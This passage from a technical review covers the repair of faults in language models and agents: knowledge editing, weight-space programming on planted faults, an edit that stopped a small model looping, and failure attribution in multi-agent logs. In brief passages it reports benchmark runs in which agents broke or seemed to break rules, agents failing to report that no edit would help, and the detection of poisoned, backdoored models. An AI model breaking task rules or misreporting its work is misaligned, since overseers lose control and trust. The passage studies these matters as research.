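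Retrieval can also disrupt a model's reasoning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) compared the steps that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct planned before and after new facts were added to its prompt. The plan should stay the same when a fact changes, which would give a similarity of 1, but none of the tested methods exceeded 0.65.

There is little evidence on large models. The largest model whose weights Cohen and colleagues edited was GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters. They edited the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 only through its prompt. ROME's average score rose with model size, from GPT-2 models with a few hundred million parameters up to GPT-NeoX, so results from small models may underestimate how well editing works in larger ones.

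### How well the replies hold up

Researchers have proposed several responses to these results, one of which is to train on better targets. *EtCon* (2025) has the model write natural reasoning that leads to the new answer, replaces the final answer with the verified fact, and discards examples whose reasoning reached a different answer. The model then learns how to reason to the new fact as well as the fact itself. This addresses the main weakness of edited reasoning models, and a target that includes the end of the answer should also help with the stopping problem in QAEdit. But on the figures above, a model edited with ROME would still get more than a fifth of the questions wrong when instructions come first, even if it always stopped at the right point.

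Another approach is to train the model once to use edits supplied in the prompt well. Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, does this with a method called Learning to Edit, which retrieves the relevant facts from a memory. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) trains a model to reason from the supplied fact before answering. Both keep the changing facts in text and train the weights to apply them. This looks sensible, because models without this training combined retrieved facts poorly on WikiBigEdit.

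AlphaEdit's results partly support the claim that newer editors hold up under free generation. After the full ZsRE sequence, its edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still worked in 69.5% of cases, while ROME and MEND had dropped to nearly zero. But AlphaEdit scored only 8.6% on implied facts.

REPAIR, a side-memory method by Wang and colleagues, improves editing accuracy by 10% to 30%, according to its paper. The paper includes tests on WikiBigEdit, but its main question-answering experiments stop at 1,000 edits. WISE, an older side-memory method, scored between 6% and 19.5% after 1,000 QAEdit edits when models generated their answers freely. Even if REPAIR added 30 percentage points to the highest of those scores, it would reach 49.5%, and more than half of its edits would still fail.

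## Planted faults and language models as repairers

A repair is hard to judge when people disagree about what the repaired model should do. Experimenters can avoid this by damaging a working model on purpose, because they then know what is wrong and how the undamaged model behaves. In late 2026, several groups gave damaged models to agents that inspect and rewrite weights without gradient training, an approach called weight-space programming. The agents undid many planted faults, sometimes without being told whether there was a fault. A script usually did about as well if its author knew what kind of fault to expect. Results are much weaker for faults that came from training.

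### What a known answer makes measurable

When a repairer fails to fix a natural fault, it may have missed the right edit, or no such edit may exist. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives this ambiguity as a reason for planting damage. An edit that undoes planted damage must exist, so a failed repair means the repairer missed it.

Experimenters can also check separately whether the repairer found the damaged place, whether the model's behaviour recovered, and whether the weights returned to their old values. For the weights, Bolla and colleagues calculate

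weight error = ‖edited weights − original weights‖ / ‖damage‖

which is 0 for an exact restoration and 1 for a damaged model that nobody has repaired.

In the two-weight example from the first section, the crude repair that leaves the weights at (0, 2) instead of (1, 2) may restore the behaviour completely, but its weight error is still 1/3.

The experiments produced more extreme cases. On the small language model Pythia-70M, one script correctly identified the two damaged layers but estimated the wrong direction within them, and the repaired model still got every test question wrong. On SmolLM2-135M, a fine-tuned adapter raised the score to 87%, above the undamaged model's 75%, but the weight error was 1.01 and perplexity on a set of technical sentences rose from 66 to 184. The adapter compensated for the damage without removing it. A developer who looked only at the task score would have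 preferred the adapter to a repair that scored 74% and left perplexity unchanged.

### A language model against scripts and search

Bolla and colleagues used five models with 70 to 500 million parameters. They added multiples of a single vector to 64 columns of the feed-forward output matrix in two layers of each model. They then tested whether each model could complete a sentence with the right adjective, such as "hot" or "cold".

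A language model then acted as the editor. It could inspect the damaged model's outputs, activations and weight statistics, and try up to five edits on a development set. It did not calculate new weights itself. It chose the layers, the method for estimating the damaged direction u, the columns and the strength α, and a program computed

W_repaired = W_damaged − αuuᵀW_damagedM

where M selects the columns. The scripts used the same operation, so the comparison shows how much the language model's choices added. A black-box search, which picks each new setting from the scores of earlier ones, also had five tries. These are the results for the three models that generate text, in percent correct, averaged over three planted faults:

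| | SmolLM2-135M | Pythia-70M | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 75.0 | 70.3 | 76.6 |
| Damaged | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One fixed script | 74.5 | 66.1 | 54.2 |
| Script with five tries | 74.5 | 66.1 | 75.5 |
| Black-box search | 74.5 | 0.0 | 76.6 |
| Language model | 74.5 | 65.6 | 76.6 |

On Pythia, the language model did much better than black-box search, but the fixed script did just as well as the language model. On Qwen2.5, the language model's lead over the fixed script came from one of its three sessions. In that session, Qwen2.5 answered only 6 of 64 test questions correctly after the language model's first edit. After a poor score on the development set, the language model switched to a direction estimated from the weights alone, and with the new edit Qwen2.5 answered 49 correctly. The script with five tries did nearly as well as the language model on average.

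The pattern was similar for harder faults. When the damage to SmolLM2 covered 256 columns per layer, black-box search scored 0%, while the language model and the script both reached 73%. Another fault combined a damaged attention head, rescaled feed-forward matrices and damaged columns. It lowered the five models' average score from 71.9% to 24.9%. The language model and a script that chose from a matched set of candidates both restored the average to 71.2%. With the column operation alone, it stayed at about 25%. Having the right operations mattered more than whether a language model or a script selected them, and the researchers had supplied operations that suited the damage.

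### The looping model

The best-known repair of this kind dealt with a fault that nobody had planted. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that reasons at length before it answers, often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and others at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had largely fixed this by editing 0.016% of Qwen's weights. GPT-6 Astra's task was to make the model better at mathematics, using a Python session and 50 forward passes, each running the model on a batch of texts.

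*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the edit from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran them through the model and subtracted the average residual stream over the productive texts from the average over the looping ones. It then scaled the difference to length 1 to get a loop direction u, the direction in which the residual stream moves when the model loops.

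A feed-forward layer's output is a weighted sum of the columns of its output matrix. If a column w points partly along u, it pushes the model towards looping whenever its neuron is active. Astra changed such columns by

w → w − α(u·w)u

If u is (1, 0) and a column is (2, 1), setting α = 1 changes the column to (0, 1), which has no component along u. Setting α = 6 changes it to (−10, 1), which has a large component in the opposite direction.

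Astra chose the edit's strength and columns by trial and error on practice problems. The unedited model solved about 9% of them. Removing the loop direction from every column in layers 15 and 19 raised this to 33%, while removing a random direction gave 12.5%, so the choice of direction mattered. The final edit used a strength of α = 6 on the 64 columns in each layer that pushed hardest towards looping, and reached 55%. It changed 131,072 weights, 1,024 in each column.

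| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, correct | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), correct | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Most of the gain came from the model finishing more of its answers, 67% instead of 7% (last row). If all the unfinished answers were wrong, about seven in ten of the finished ones were right. The edit therefore seems to have let the model use an ability it already had. Takehi and colleagues reached the same conclusion and tested it on Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that Gemma's score went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

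The result is sound, since an engineer at Hugging Face rebuilt the edit from the logs and reran the evaluation. It is less clear how reliably Astra would find such an edit. The MIT group ran Astra only once for each budget of forward passes, and with 25 passes instead of 50, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%.

### Cheaper ways to stop the loops

According to Qwen's documentation, the model tends to loop under the sampling settings used in the test. Maier notes that the MIT group did not compare the edit with simpler remedies, such as other settings. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Pyke in which the gain shrank sharply under different sampling settings. A user could also switch off the model's long reasoning, which is where the loops occur. The weight edit is useful only to the extent that the edited model scores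 higher than the unedited model does in that mode.

Barry showed that much of Astra's search was unnecessary. At each token, the edit adds (v·h)u to the residual stream, where h holds the layer's activations and v has one number per column. Astra spent about 8 of its 10 hours choosing v. But the requirements on v are linear, so a linear program, the same tool that provable repair uses, can choose it:

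minimise Σ|vⱼ| subject to

v·h ≤ −δ for tokens inside a loop, and

|v·h| ≤ ε for tokens of productive reasoning

Suppose a looping token activates two columns with strengths 3 and 1, and a productive token activates them with strengths 0 and 2. Then v = (−2, 0) shifts the looping token by −6, does not shift the productive one, and changes only the first column. With real data, no v meets every requirement, so the program allows violations but penalizes them. Each solution took about a minute. Barry kept only eight columns per layer.

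| | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 | 16,291 |
| Linear program, automatic direction | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 | 16,271 |

For the last row, a simple repetition detector labelled the tokens, so finding the direction did not involve a language model. The layers and the idea that one direction could account for the loops still came from Astra's work, so the script replaces the search only after someone has worked out what to search for.

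Barry also found that a steering vector, which acts only while the model runs, has the same effect. A developer who controls the software around the model can therefore get the benefit without editing the weights, and can switch the vector off. The result also weakens any claim that Astra found the faulty weights, because editing those columns could push the model out of a loop even if the loop started elsewhere.

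### Faults that nobody named

In their experiments, Bolla and colleagues told the editor that something was wrong. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) told the editor this in only one round of tests. They used four image models: two classifiers, a model that labels every pixel, and a detector that draws boxes around objects. They introduced faults that can occur when someone moves a model to a new system, such as reversed colour channels, filters stored upside down and back to front, or box coordinates in the wrong order.

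A Claude Opus 5.5 agent received a model's weights and a few hundred labelled images, and could run the model up to 50 times. Without a copy of the original model, it had to decide whether there was a fault and, if so, name it and correct it by editing the weights. A repair counted as successful if it restored at least 80% of the lost score. The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and edited none of the 21 sound ones. Leaving sound models unedited is an advantage over fine-tuning all the weights on the same images, which lowered the accuracy of sound classifiers by 1.9 to 13 points.

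Whether a repair succeeded depended mostly on the diagnosis. Repairs succeeded in 115 of the 124 runs where the agent correctly identified both the fault and its location, and in none of the 13 runs where the diagnosis was wrong. Many of these faults are easy to reverse once identified. For example, if a filter has been flipped, flipping it again restores it exactly.

In one fault, the detector's score for "background" had a constant added to it. Two of three agents worked out the constant from the weights alone. During training, the gradient of the loss for the bias of class k is

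∂L/∂βₖ = pₖ − 1 if k is the right class, and pₖ otherwise

The probabilities pₖ sum to 1 and exactly one class is right, so the gradients sum to zero. Ordinary gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the biases. If the biases started near zero, they should still sum to about zero after training. The agents found a sum of 6.03, all of it in the background entry, and subtracted it, which was close to the true constant of 6.

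#### When a script does as well

After the main rounds, Li and colleagues wrote the best script they could, using what they had learned from the agents' solutions. The script tries a list of possible faults and keeps a correction if the score improves on both halves of the labelled images. It repaired 30 of the 48 faulty segmentation and detection models, compared with 33 for the agent, and also left the sound ones alone.

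They then introduced five kinds of fault that the script did not cover, such as a layer with the sign of its weights reversed. The agent repaired all 15 models, with a median of four runs each, and the script repaired 4. This comparison favours the agent because the researchers chose faults they knew the script did not cover. Five more tests would presumably have let the script match the agent. The agent's advantage is that nobody has to list the possible faults in advance, and its solutions can later be added to a script.

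Li and colleagues recommend first comparing the faulty model with the original, if the original is available. This comparison finds most conversion errors directly, without an agent or a clever script. They suggest using a script for known kinds of fault and an agent for unknown ones.

#### What the agent missed

The agent declared 12 faulty models sound, nine of them vision Transformers and three of them detectors. The other two kinds of model contain batch-normalisation layers, which store the average and spread of each channel's activations from training. The agent could measure the same statistics on new images and look for the first layer where they differed from the stored ones. The vision Transformer stores nothing comparable, and the detector's stored statistics don't match its activations even when it is sound.

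To test this explanation, Li and colleagues gave the agent activation statistics from a fault-free vision Transformer. With them, the agent repaired 8 of 12 faulty models and missed none, compared with 4 repaired and 4 missed without them. Large language models are also Transformers and generally have no batch-normalisation layers, so an agent examining one would probably have the same difficulty with small faults unless the developer had saved such statistics earlier.

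The agent had two other weaknesses that are likely to matter for language models. When a fault had shuffled a layer's inputs, the agent often found the layer but could not work out the order of its 256 channels. When a model had two faults, the agent tended to stop after repairing the larger one. In 12 runs with both a shuffled layer and a single flipped filter, no agent found the filter.

### A model that repairs a damaged copy of itself

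Fan and colleagues planted a fault in a much larger language model, Qwen3.5-27B. They overwrote eight rows of the feed-forward output matrix in layer 30 of 64 with random noise whose standard deviation was 200 times that of the matrix's weights. An undamaged copy of the same model acted as the repairer. They told it only that some values were corrupt, and let it read the damaged weights and run the damaged copy up to 20 times.

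After several edits that did not help, the model divided the largest weight in each output matrix by the median weight. This ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. The model then limited every weight in the damaged matrix to 15 times the median. It applied the same limit to 19 undamaged matrices that it had also flagged as suspect.

On 200 unseen mathematics problems in text form, the damaged copy scored 0% and the repaired copy 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the score was 55.0%. The unnecessary changes to undamaged matrices therefore lowered the score by 22 points. The size of the edit did not predict this side effect, since the whole edit altered only 0.013% of the weights in the 20 matrices.

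On six image benchmarks, the damaged copy scored 7.3% and the repaired copy scored 70.2%, which is 83% of the undamaged model's score. The model had tested its edit only on text, so the image results are good evidence that it reduced the damage itself rather than just fitting the practice problems. The text score may have recovered less because those problems need long reasoning, where small errors can add up.

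Behaviour recovered after the repair because the noise in the eight rows had become too small to do much harm. The repair did not restore the original weights, as the new values have no correlation with them.

Smaller models from the same family had the same task and tools. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models submitted edits that left their damaged copies at 0%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. Their results fit that conclusion, but each model had only one repair session, so the size at which the ability appears is uncertain.

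Fan and colleagues did not compare the language model's repairs with those of a script. Li and colleagues did the same kind of damage to image classifiers and a segmentation model, and a script that sets unusually large rows to zero restored 94% to 100% of the lost score. A script might well work here too, since a ratio of 1,397 stands out. Fan and colleagues had to use very strong noise because weaker noise did not break the 27-billion-parameter model. Random noise in a few rows may therefore be rather easy to find, because noise strong enough to break a large model is also conspicuous.

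The 27-billion-parameter model also edited its own undamaged weights in eight sessions, withdrawing its edit in five and submitting one in three. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 points, mainly because fewer answers ran out of tokens. As in the Qwen3.5-0.8B case, the model could already solve these problems but often failed to finish.

### How agents do across many tasks

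Single cases do not show how often agents succeed. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested five models on up to 42 tasks, with networks ranging from 2,000 parameters to 7 billion. Each task has a score between 0 and 1:

score = G · e^(−2.23D) · (1 − 0.1u) · (1 − 0.1c)

Here G is the improvement on the task, D is the loss of other abilities, u is the size of the edit, and c is the computation used. A complete fix that reduces the model's other abilities by 10% scores at most 0.8. The table gives the averages for the two best agents.

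| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading what a network does | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Fixing a fault | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Writing a network from nothing | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

GPT-6.1-sol did not attempt four of the 13 fixing tasks, so its score of 0.57 is not directly comparable with the other agents' scores. These four tasks involve reasoning loops like those in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Claude Opus 5.5 scored above zero on three of them and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one, while the other two agents that tried scored zero on all four. Marasini and colleagues report that the agents largely failed to correct a specific behaviour without harming the model's general abilities.

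The scores are lower limits because runs that broke a rule, or seemed to, count as zero until someone reviews them, which affected 11 of Opus's 77 runs. For about half of the tasks, the reference solution used something the agents were not allowed to use, such as gradient training, so part of the gap may come from the restrictions.

To recognize an impossible edit, an agent had to decide whether a model had a blocked ability, as Qwen did, or lacked the ability altogether, as Gemma seemed to. The three Claude models did about as well as random guessing. A developer who asks an agent for an improvement therefore can't rely on it to report when no edit will help.

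### From planted faults to learned ones

Bolla and colleagues also produced faults through training, and these faults are more like the errors that developers want to repair. They trained four of their models further on unrelated material, with far too high a learning rate, or with the wrong labels. Before this extra training, the average score on the original task was 71.9%.

| Cause of the fault | Faulty model | After scripted weight edits | After fine-tuning an adapter |
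|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated material | 34.9 | 35.5 | 74.6 |
| Learning rate too high | 60.2 | 60.8 | 76.8 |
| Wrong labels | 50.8 | 50.8 | 71.9 |

The scripted edits made almost no difference. Fine-tuning raised every score, but it used 32 labelled examples of the test task, so some of its gain may come from relearning the task. The table does not include a language model as editor, so an agent might have found something the scripts missed. However, agents and scripts had performed similarly on planted damage when they had the same operations.

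*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) found a similar divide with GPT-6 Astra. Its repairs passed all 59 tests whose right answer followed from the weights alone, but only 25 of the 79 that measured how the repaired network behaved on real data Astra had not seen. The repair tasks include undoing a classifier's additional training on wrongly labelled photographs. The networks were all small, so size does not explain the failures. Newer agents may do better, since accuracy on a set of especially hard tasks rose sharply from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

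These experiments make it fairly clear why learned faults are harder to repair than planted ones. Planted noise in eight rows produces extreme values, and a planted sign reversal contradicts the statistics stored in the next layer. Training changes many weights a little and adjusts them to one another, so there may be no outlier to find. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, and faulty behavior probably involves at least as many.

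If a fault comes from pretraining, there is also no sound earlier version of the model to use as a reference. The weight error and the full list of behaviour that the repair should preserve are then undefined.

Agents can sometimes detect that training has introduced a fault, but they are not yet good at identifying what the fault is. In tests by Goworek and colleagues, Astra read the weights of small language models without running any code. In 10 of 10 runs it picked out a model that the researchers had poisoned during training, and in 7 of 10 it picked out one they had poisoned afterwards. It never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour, so its findings did not show what to repair.

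Language models may also sometimes appear to understand weights when they are relying on familiarity. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Claude recognised the dataset and separated the outputs for vehicles from those for animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the labels, Claude still found the two groups, but it misidentified every pair of classes that it interpreted because it assumed the usual order. Ahmed did not test editing, and Li and colleagues' agent repaired 8 of 9 faulty copies of an unpublished model. But an agent that relies on what is typical could misjudge a fault in an unusual model.

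Tests with planted noise and permutations therefore give good evidence about similar faults, such as conversion errors and corrupted memory. But developers can often fix those by reloading the original file, and in live services the fault may lie outside the weights. For learned faults, these tests are more useful as a minimum requirement. A method that can't find eight rows of strong noise is unlikely to correct a habit that training has spread over many layers, but passing the test is only weak evidence that it can.

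A more informative experiment would train a realistic fault into a large model, hide the earlier version from the repairer, and use that version only for scoring. Bolla and colleagues did this with models of up to 500 million parameters. For a large model such as the misaligned GPT-4o, the experiment would test whether an agent could find a weight edit that works as well as OpenAI's corrective fine-tuning.

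## Finding and fixing faults in agents

The planted faults in the previous section were all in a network's weights. When an agent fails, the cause may be elsewhere, and the developer has to find it before choosing a repair. The best methods identify the step that caused the failure in about half of short logs and a quarter of long ones. Most repairs that researchers have tested change an agent's instructions or stored notes. Very few studies have edited the weights of a model that works as an agent.

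### Where the fault can be

An agent has several parts that can be faulty:

- The model's weights may produce a bad habit, such as overlooking the word "not".
- The instructions may be ambiguous or omit a rule.
- A tool may return wrong or incomplete data.
- The memory, where the agent keeps notes between steps or tasks, may hold an outdated entry.
- The controlling code, often called the harness, may stop the agent too early or let it repeat a step forever.
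- When several models work together, one may pass on a wrong result or leave out something the next one needs.

An agent's failure often doesn't show which part of the agent caused it. *ProbeAgent* (2026) points out that the same outcome can have different causes, which need different fixes. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts failures by whether they appear in the reasoning, control flow or actions recorded in the log. It counts missing information in the model's input as a reasoning failure, although the fault might be in the memory or code that should have supplied it.

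The best-known classification of agent failures is MAST (Cemri et al., 2025). It lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task or roles, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that the MAST team also found frequent failures to check results properly in successful runs, so finding one in a failed run does not show that it caused the failure. The MAST team's changes to system design brought improvements of 9.4% and 15.6%, which suggests that at least some of the faults were outside the models' weights.

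### A wrong price in a travel plan

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, describe a failed run in which several agents planned a three-day trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale for one person, with a budget of $1,200. The log has 223 steps, and the error develops as follows:

1. At step 72, a search returns prices for several places to stay but doesn't specify whether they are per night.
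2. At steps 73 to 77, the accommodation agent notes five candidates and records each price as the total for two nights. One is a flat called Lefferts Garden, at $317.
3. At step 83, the same agent recommends Lefferts Garden and calculates that $172 of the budget remains.
4. At step 86, the planning agent assigns this money to food and activities.
5. A checking agent approves the budget and later rechecks the accommodation without noticing the error. The managing agent corrects a separate $100 arithmetic error but leaves the $317 as it is.
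6. At step 220, the final plan lists the flat for both nights without a price.

The prices were per night, so two nights cost $634. With flights at $596, the total was $1,230 before food or local transport. The mistake occurred 147 steps before the final plan, which shows no sign of it.

Even here, the right repair is not obvious. The human labellers blamed the accommodation agent at step 73. But the search tool's output did not specify what the prices meant, and adding "per night" might have prevented the error without any change to the model. The benchmark's evaluation had also failed the plan for breaches of common sense and never ran the budget test, so correcting the price alone might not have made the run succeed.

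### How often programs find the responsible step

Failure attribution means finding which component and which step caused an agent's task to fail. The 2025 Who&When dataset made this a standard test. It contains 184 failed runs from multi-agent systems, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. In the original experiments, language models read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly judged which half contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

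Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, repeated the three procedures with newer models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max. Accuracy ranged from 41% to 64% for identifying the agent at fault and from 15% to 38% for identifying the step, depending on the procedure and model. Their method, DeFA, reached 72.3% and 52.7%. It records which earlier steps each step takes information from, marks suspicious steps and traces how their errors spread. A language model then picks the decisive step. In one log, an agent retrieved a correct table of films at step 12, another overlooked a film in it at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong count. DeFA correctly chose step 16. Tracing the error's path helps, since accuracy for the step fell from 52.7% to 40.2% when Deng and colleagues hid the links between steps from the model that makes the final choice.

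*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach. Its program learns from labelled failures which words and word fragments distinguish the decisive step from the others in the same log. Zhang and colleagues built RCTA for long logs. It summarises the log in segments, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps, and checks whether the error was already in an earlier instruction. The table shows how these methods did on different kinds of failure.

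| Dataset | Failures | Average steps | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro, text logs | 6,257, planted | 6 | RecordRoute | – | 90.9% |
| Who&When | 184, natural | 22 | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant | 218, natural | 27 | RecordRoute | – | 27.1% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140, natural | 156 | RCTA | 51.1% | 24.1% |

Length explains part of the difference. DeFA identified the correct step in only 17.2% of Who&When logs with 33 to 130 steps. The amount of training data also differs. RecordRoute trained on about 5,000 planted failures but fewer than 200 natural ones from TraceElephant. Planted errors may also be easier to recognise from their wording, since a program that only compares words found nine in ten of them. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) calls attribution on the single-agent logs in Who&When Pro nearly saturated, but that does not mean programs can reliably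 find the causes of ordinary failures.

RCTA correctly names the responsible agent 51.1% of the time in LongRCA Bench. That is a rather modest gain over always naming the agent most often at fault in that type of task, which would be right 40.3% of the time.

User complaints could help narrow the search for a fault's cause. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a message in which a user points out an error and traces the error back through the log. On telecommunications logs with real complaints, SIRCA's recall (the share of true causes it found) was 32.5% higher in relative terms than the best competitor's. A combined score that also penalises false alarms was only 9.6% higher, so SIRCA probably also flagged more steps that were not causes.

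### How reliable the labels are

All these scores depend on knowing the true cause. For LongRCA Bench, 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science read the logs, typically spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. When two students labelled the same log, they named the same agent in 66.1% of cases and the same step in 40.3%. In 38.1% of cases, the steps they named were more than 20 apart. Two experts then settled the disagreements, and the team removed 60 of the 1,200 logs because the cause remained ambiguous or the label was invalid or poorly supported.

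The programs' scores look better when compared with the low agreement between people. On the 294 logs with several labels, RCTA matched the step chosen by a randomly picked student 23.5% of the time on average, which is well below human agreement but much closer to it than to 100%. RCTA is also inconsistent. When Zhang and colleagues ran it three times on 30 logs, any two runs chose the same step in only 50% to 57% of the logs.

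People agree more easily on the kind of failure. The experts who developed MAST reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect. But a developer who knows only that a failure is classed as "weak checking" still has to find the faulty check.

Some of the disagreement about steps may come from how the faulty step is defined. Who&When looks for the earliest error whose correction would have let the task succeed, while TraceElephant looks for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. In the travel plan, the misread price came at step 73, but the managing agent could still have corrected it more than a hundred steps later. The first definition is more useful for preventing the error, and the second for deciding where to add a check.

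*Who&When Pro* avoids human judgement by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error. This produced 12,326 failed runs whose cause is known. However, as with damage planted in weights, the injected errors may not resemble those that agents make on their own.

Neither kind of label shows whether the weights caused the failure. The agents in a system may all use the same model and differ only in their instructions and tools. Even a correct answer such as "accommodation agent, step 73" doesn't show whether to change the model, its instructions or the search tool. So we can't use these datasets to measure how often an agent's failure comes from its weights.

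### Changing one step and running again

Counterfactual replay tests a suspected cause directly. The developer keeps the log up to the suspicious step, replaces that step with a corrected one, and lets the agent continue from there. *HPFA* (2026) defines the cause as the earliest step for which this can lead to success. In slightly simplified notation:

cause = min { k : replay(s₁ … sₖ₋₁, s′ₖ) succeeds for some s′ₖ }

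Here s₁ … sₖ₋₁ are the unchanged earlier steps and s′ₖ is the replacement.

This definition can mislead when agents behave randomly. Suppose an agent completes a task in 30% of attempts. If the developer replaces the first step with an equally good one and tries three times, at least one attempt succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The rule would then blame the first step, although nothing was wrong with it. Comparing success rates avoids this:

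effect(k) = P(success | step k corrected) − P(success | step k unchanged)

In both cases, the agent has to redo all the later steps several times. In a related comparison, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same model regenerate a step and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. So far, its tests have covered only artificial systems with known causes.

Replay can also correct a wrong diagnosis. *REFLECT* applies a repair designed for the suspected error, reruns the agent, and uses any change in the outcome to refine its estimate of which step caused the failure. *AgenTracer* uses replay and planted errors to label training data. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this data outperformed much larger models, such as Gemini-2.5-Pro, by up to 18.18% on Who&When.

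Many attribution methods don't rerun the agent to test a correction. DeFA and SIRCA, for example, ask a language model whether the correction would have helped. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a finished log isn't enough to distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. This seems right in principle, though the model's guess may still be useful for deciding which steps to replay first.

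Replaying an agent's run from a saved state is reliable only if the state is fully restored. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then compared restored runs with the original ones. The saved files were identical, but the continuations differed in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator. When the researchers restored that too, all 24 matched. The differences never changed the final grade, but the tests used a fixed script instead of a language model, so it is unclear how much such errors affect replays of real agents.

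A further problem is that restoring files doesn't undo an agent's actions in the outside world, such as sending an email. *Before the Fall* includes refunds, emails and stock changes among its 120 test tasks. It compares the probability of failure from a point partway through the log with the probability from the beginning. If the agent would nearly always have failed from the beginning, no single later step caused the failure, and the model may lack the ability to do the task. A different or further trained model seems most worth trying in those cases.

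The same technique could test which part of an agent to repair. In the travel example, a developer could replay step 73 with "per night" added to the search result, with a sentence about prices added to the instructions, or with edited weights. If the clearer search result nearly always prevents the error, there is little reason to edit the model. None of the replay studies described here includes edited weights in such a comparison.

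### Repairs that leave the weights alone

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) distinguishes between correcting the current run and preventing the same mistake in future runs. AgentDebug mainly corrects the current run. It looks for the critical error in the log, then restarts the agent from that step with feedback on the error. This can rescue the task, but the agent itself is unchanged and may well repeat the mistake on the next one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also note that AgentDebug's paper doesn't explain how it restores the earlier state.

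Revising an agent's prompt can keep it from repeating mistakes. In *GEPA* (2025), a language model reads records of the agent's attempts, works out in words what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt. GEPA tests the new versions and keeps a pool of prompts that do well on different examples. Across six tasks, it outperformed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, by 6% on average and by up to 20%, while using up to 35 times fewer attempts.

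This is good evidence for trying prompt changes before training the model. GEPA may do better partly because it can use the details in the log, while GRPO learns only from a score for each attempt. But GRPO is general training rather than a targeted repair, so the result doesn't show how prompt revision compares with a small weight edit.

Another form of written repair is to revise a skill, a reusable set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to revise a skill for working with spreadsheets, learning from 100 tasks and testing on another 100. In four experiments, accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the same revision process without DeFA. The largest gain was from 63% to 78%. With only 100 test tasks, the smaller gains could partly be chance, but accuracy was higher with DeFA in all four experiments.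 This result shows that attribution can be useful even when it often picks the wrong step.

Memory can also strongly affect behaviour. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Liu and others in which agents played a repeated game and remembered 80 earlier rounds. Replacing most of these memories with records of cooperation, without changing the model's weights, raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%. The effect was smaller in weaker models. Bad memories can therefore make an agent behave as though its model were faulty, and editing the model would not remove them.

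These studies give no comparable figures for repairing a tool. Developers would treat such repairs as ordinary programming, and repairing the tool is probably the best way to fix a missing unit in a search result.

The table compares the options.

| Repair | Main cost | How to undo it | What else it may affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart with feedback | Part of one run | No lasting change to the agent | Only the current task |
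| New prompt | Test runs, and extra text at every step | Restore the old text | Every task that uses the prompt |
| New skill or memory entry | Diagnosis and test runs | Delete the entry | Tasks that load the entry |
| New tool or harness code | Programming and testing | Restore the old code | Every agent that uses the code |
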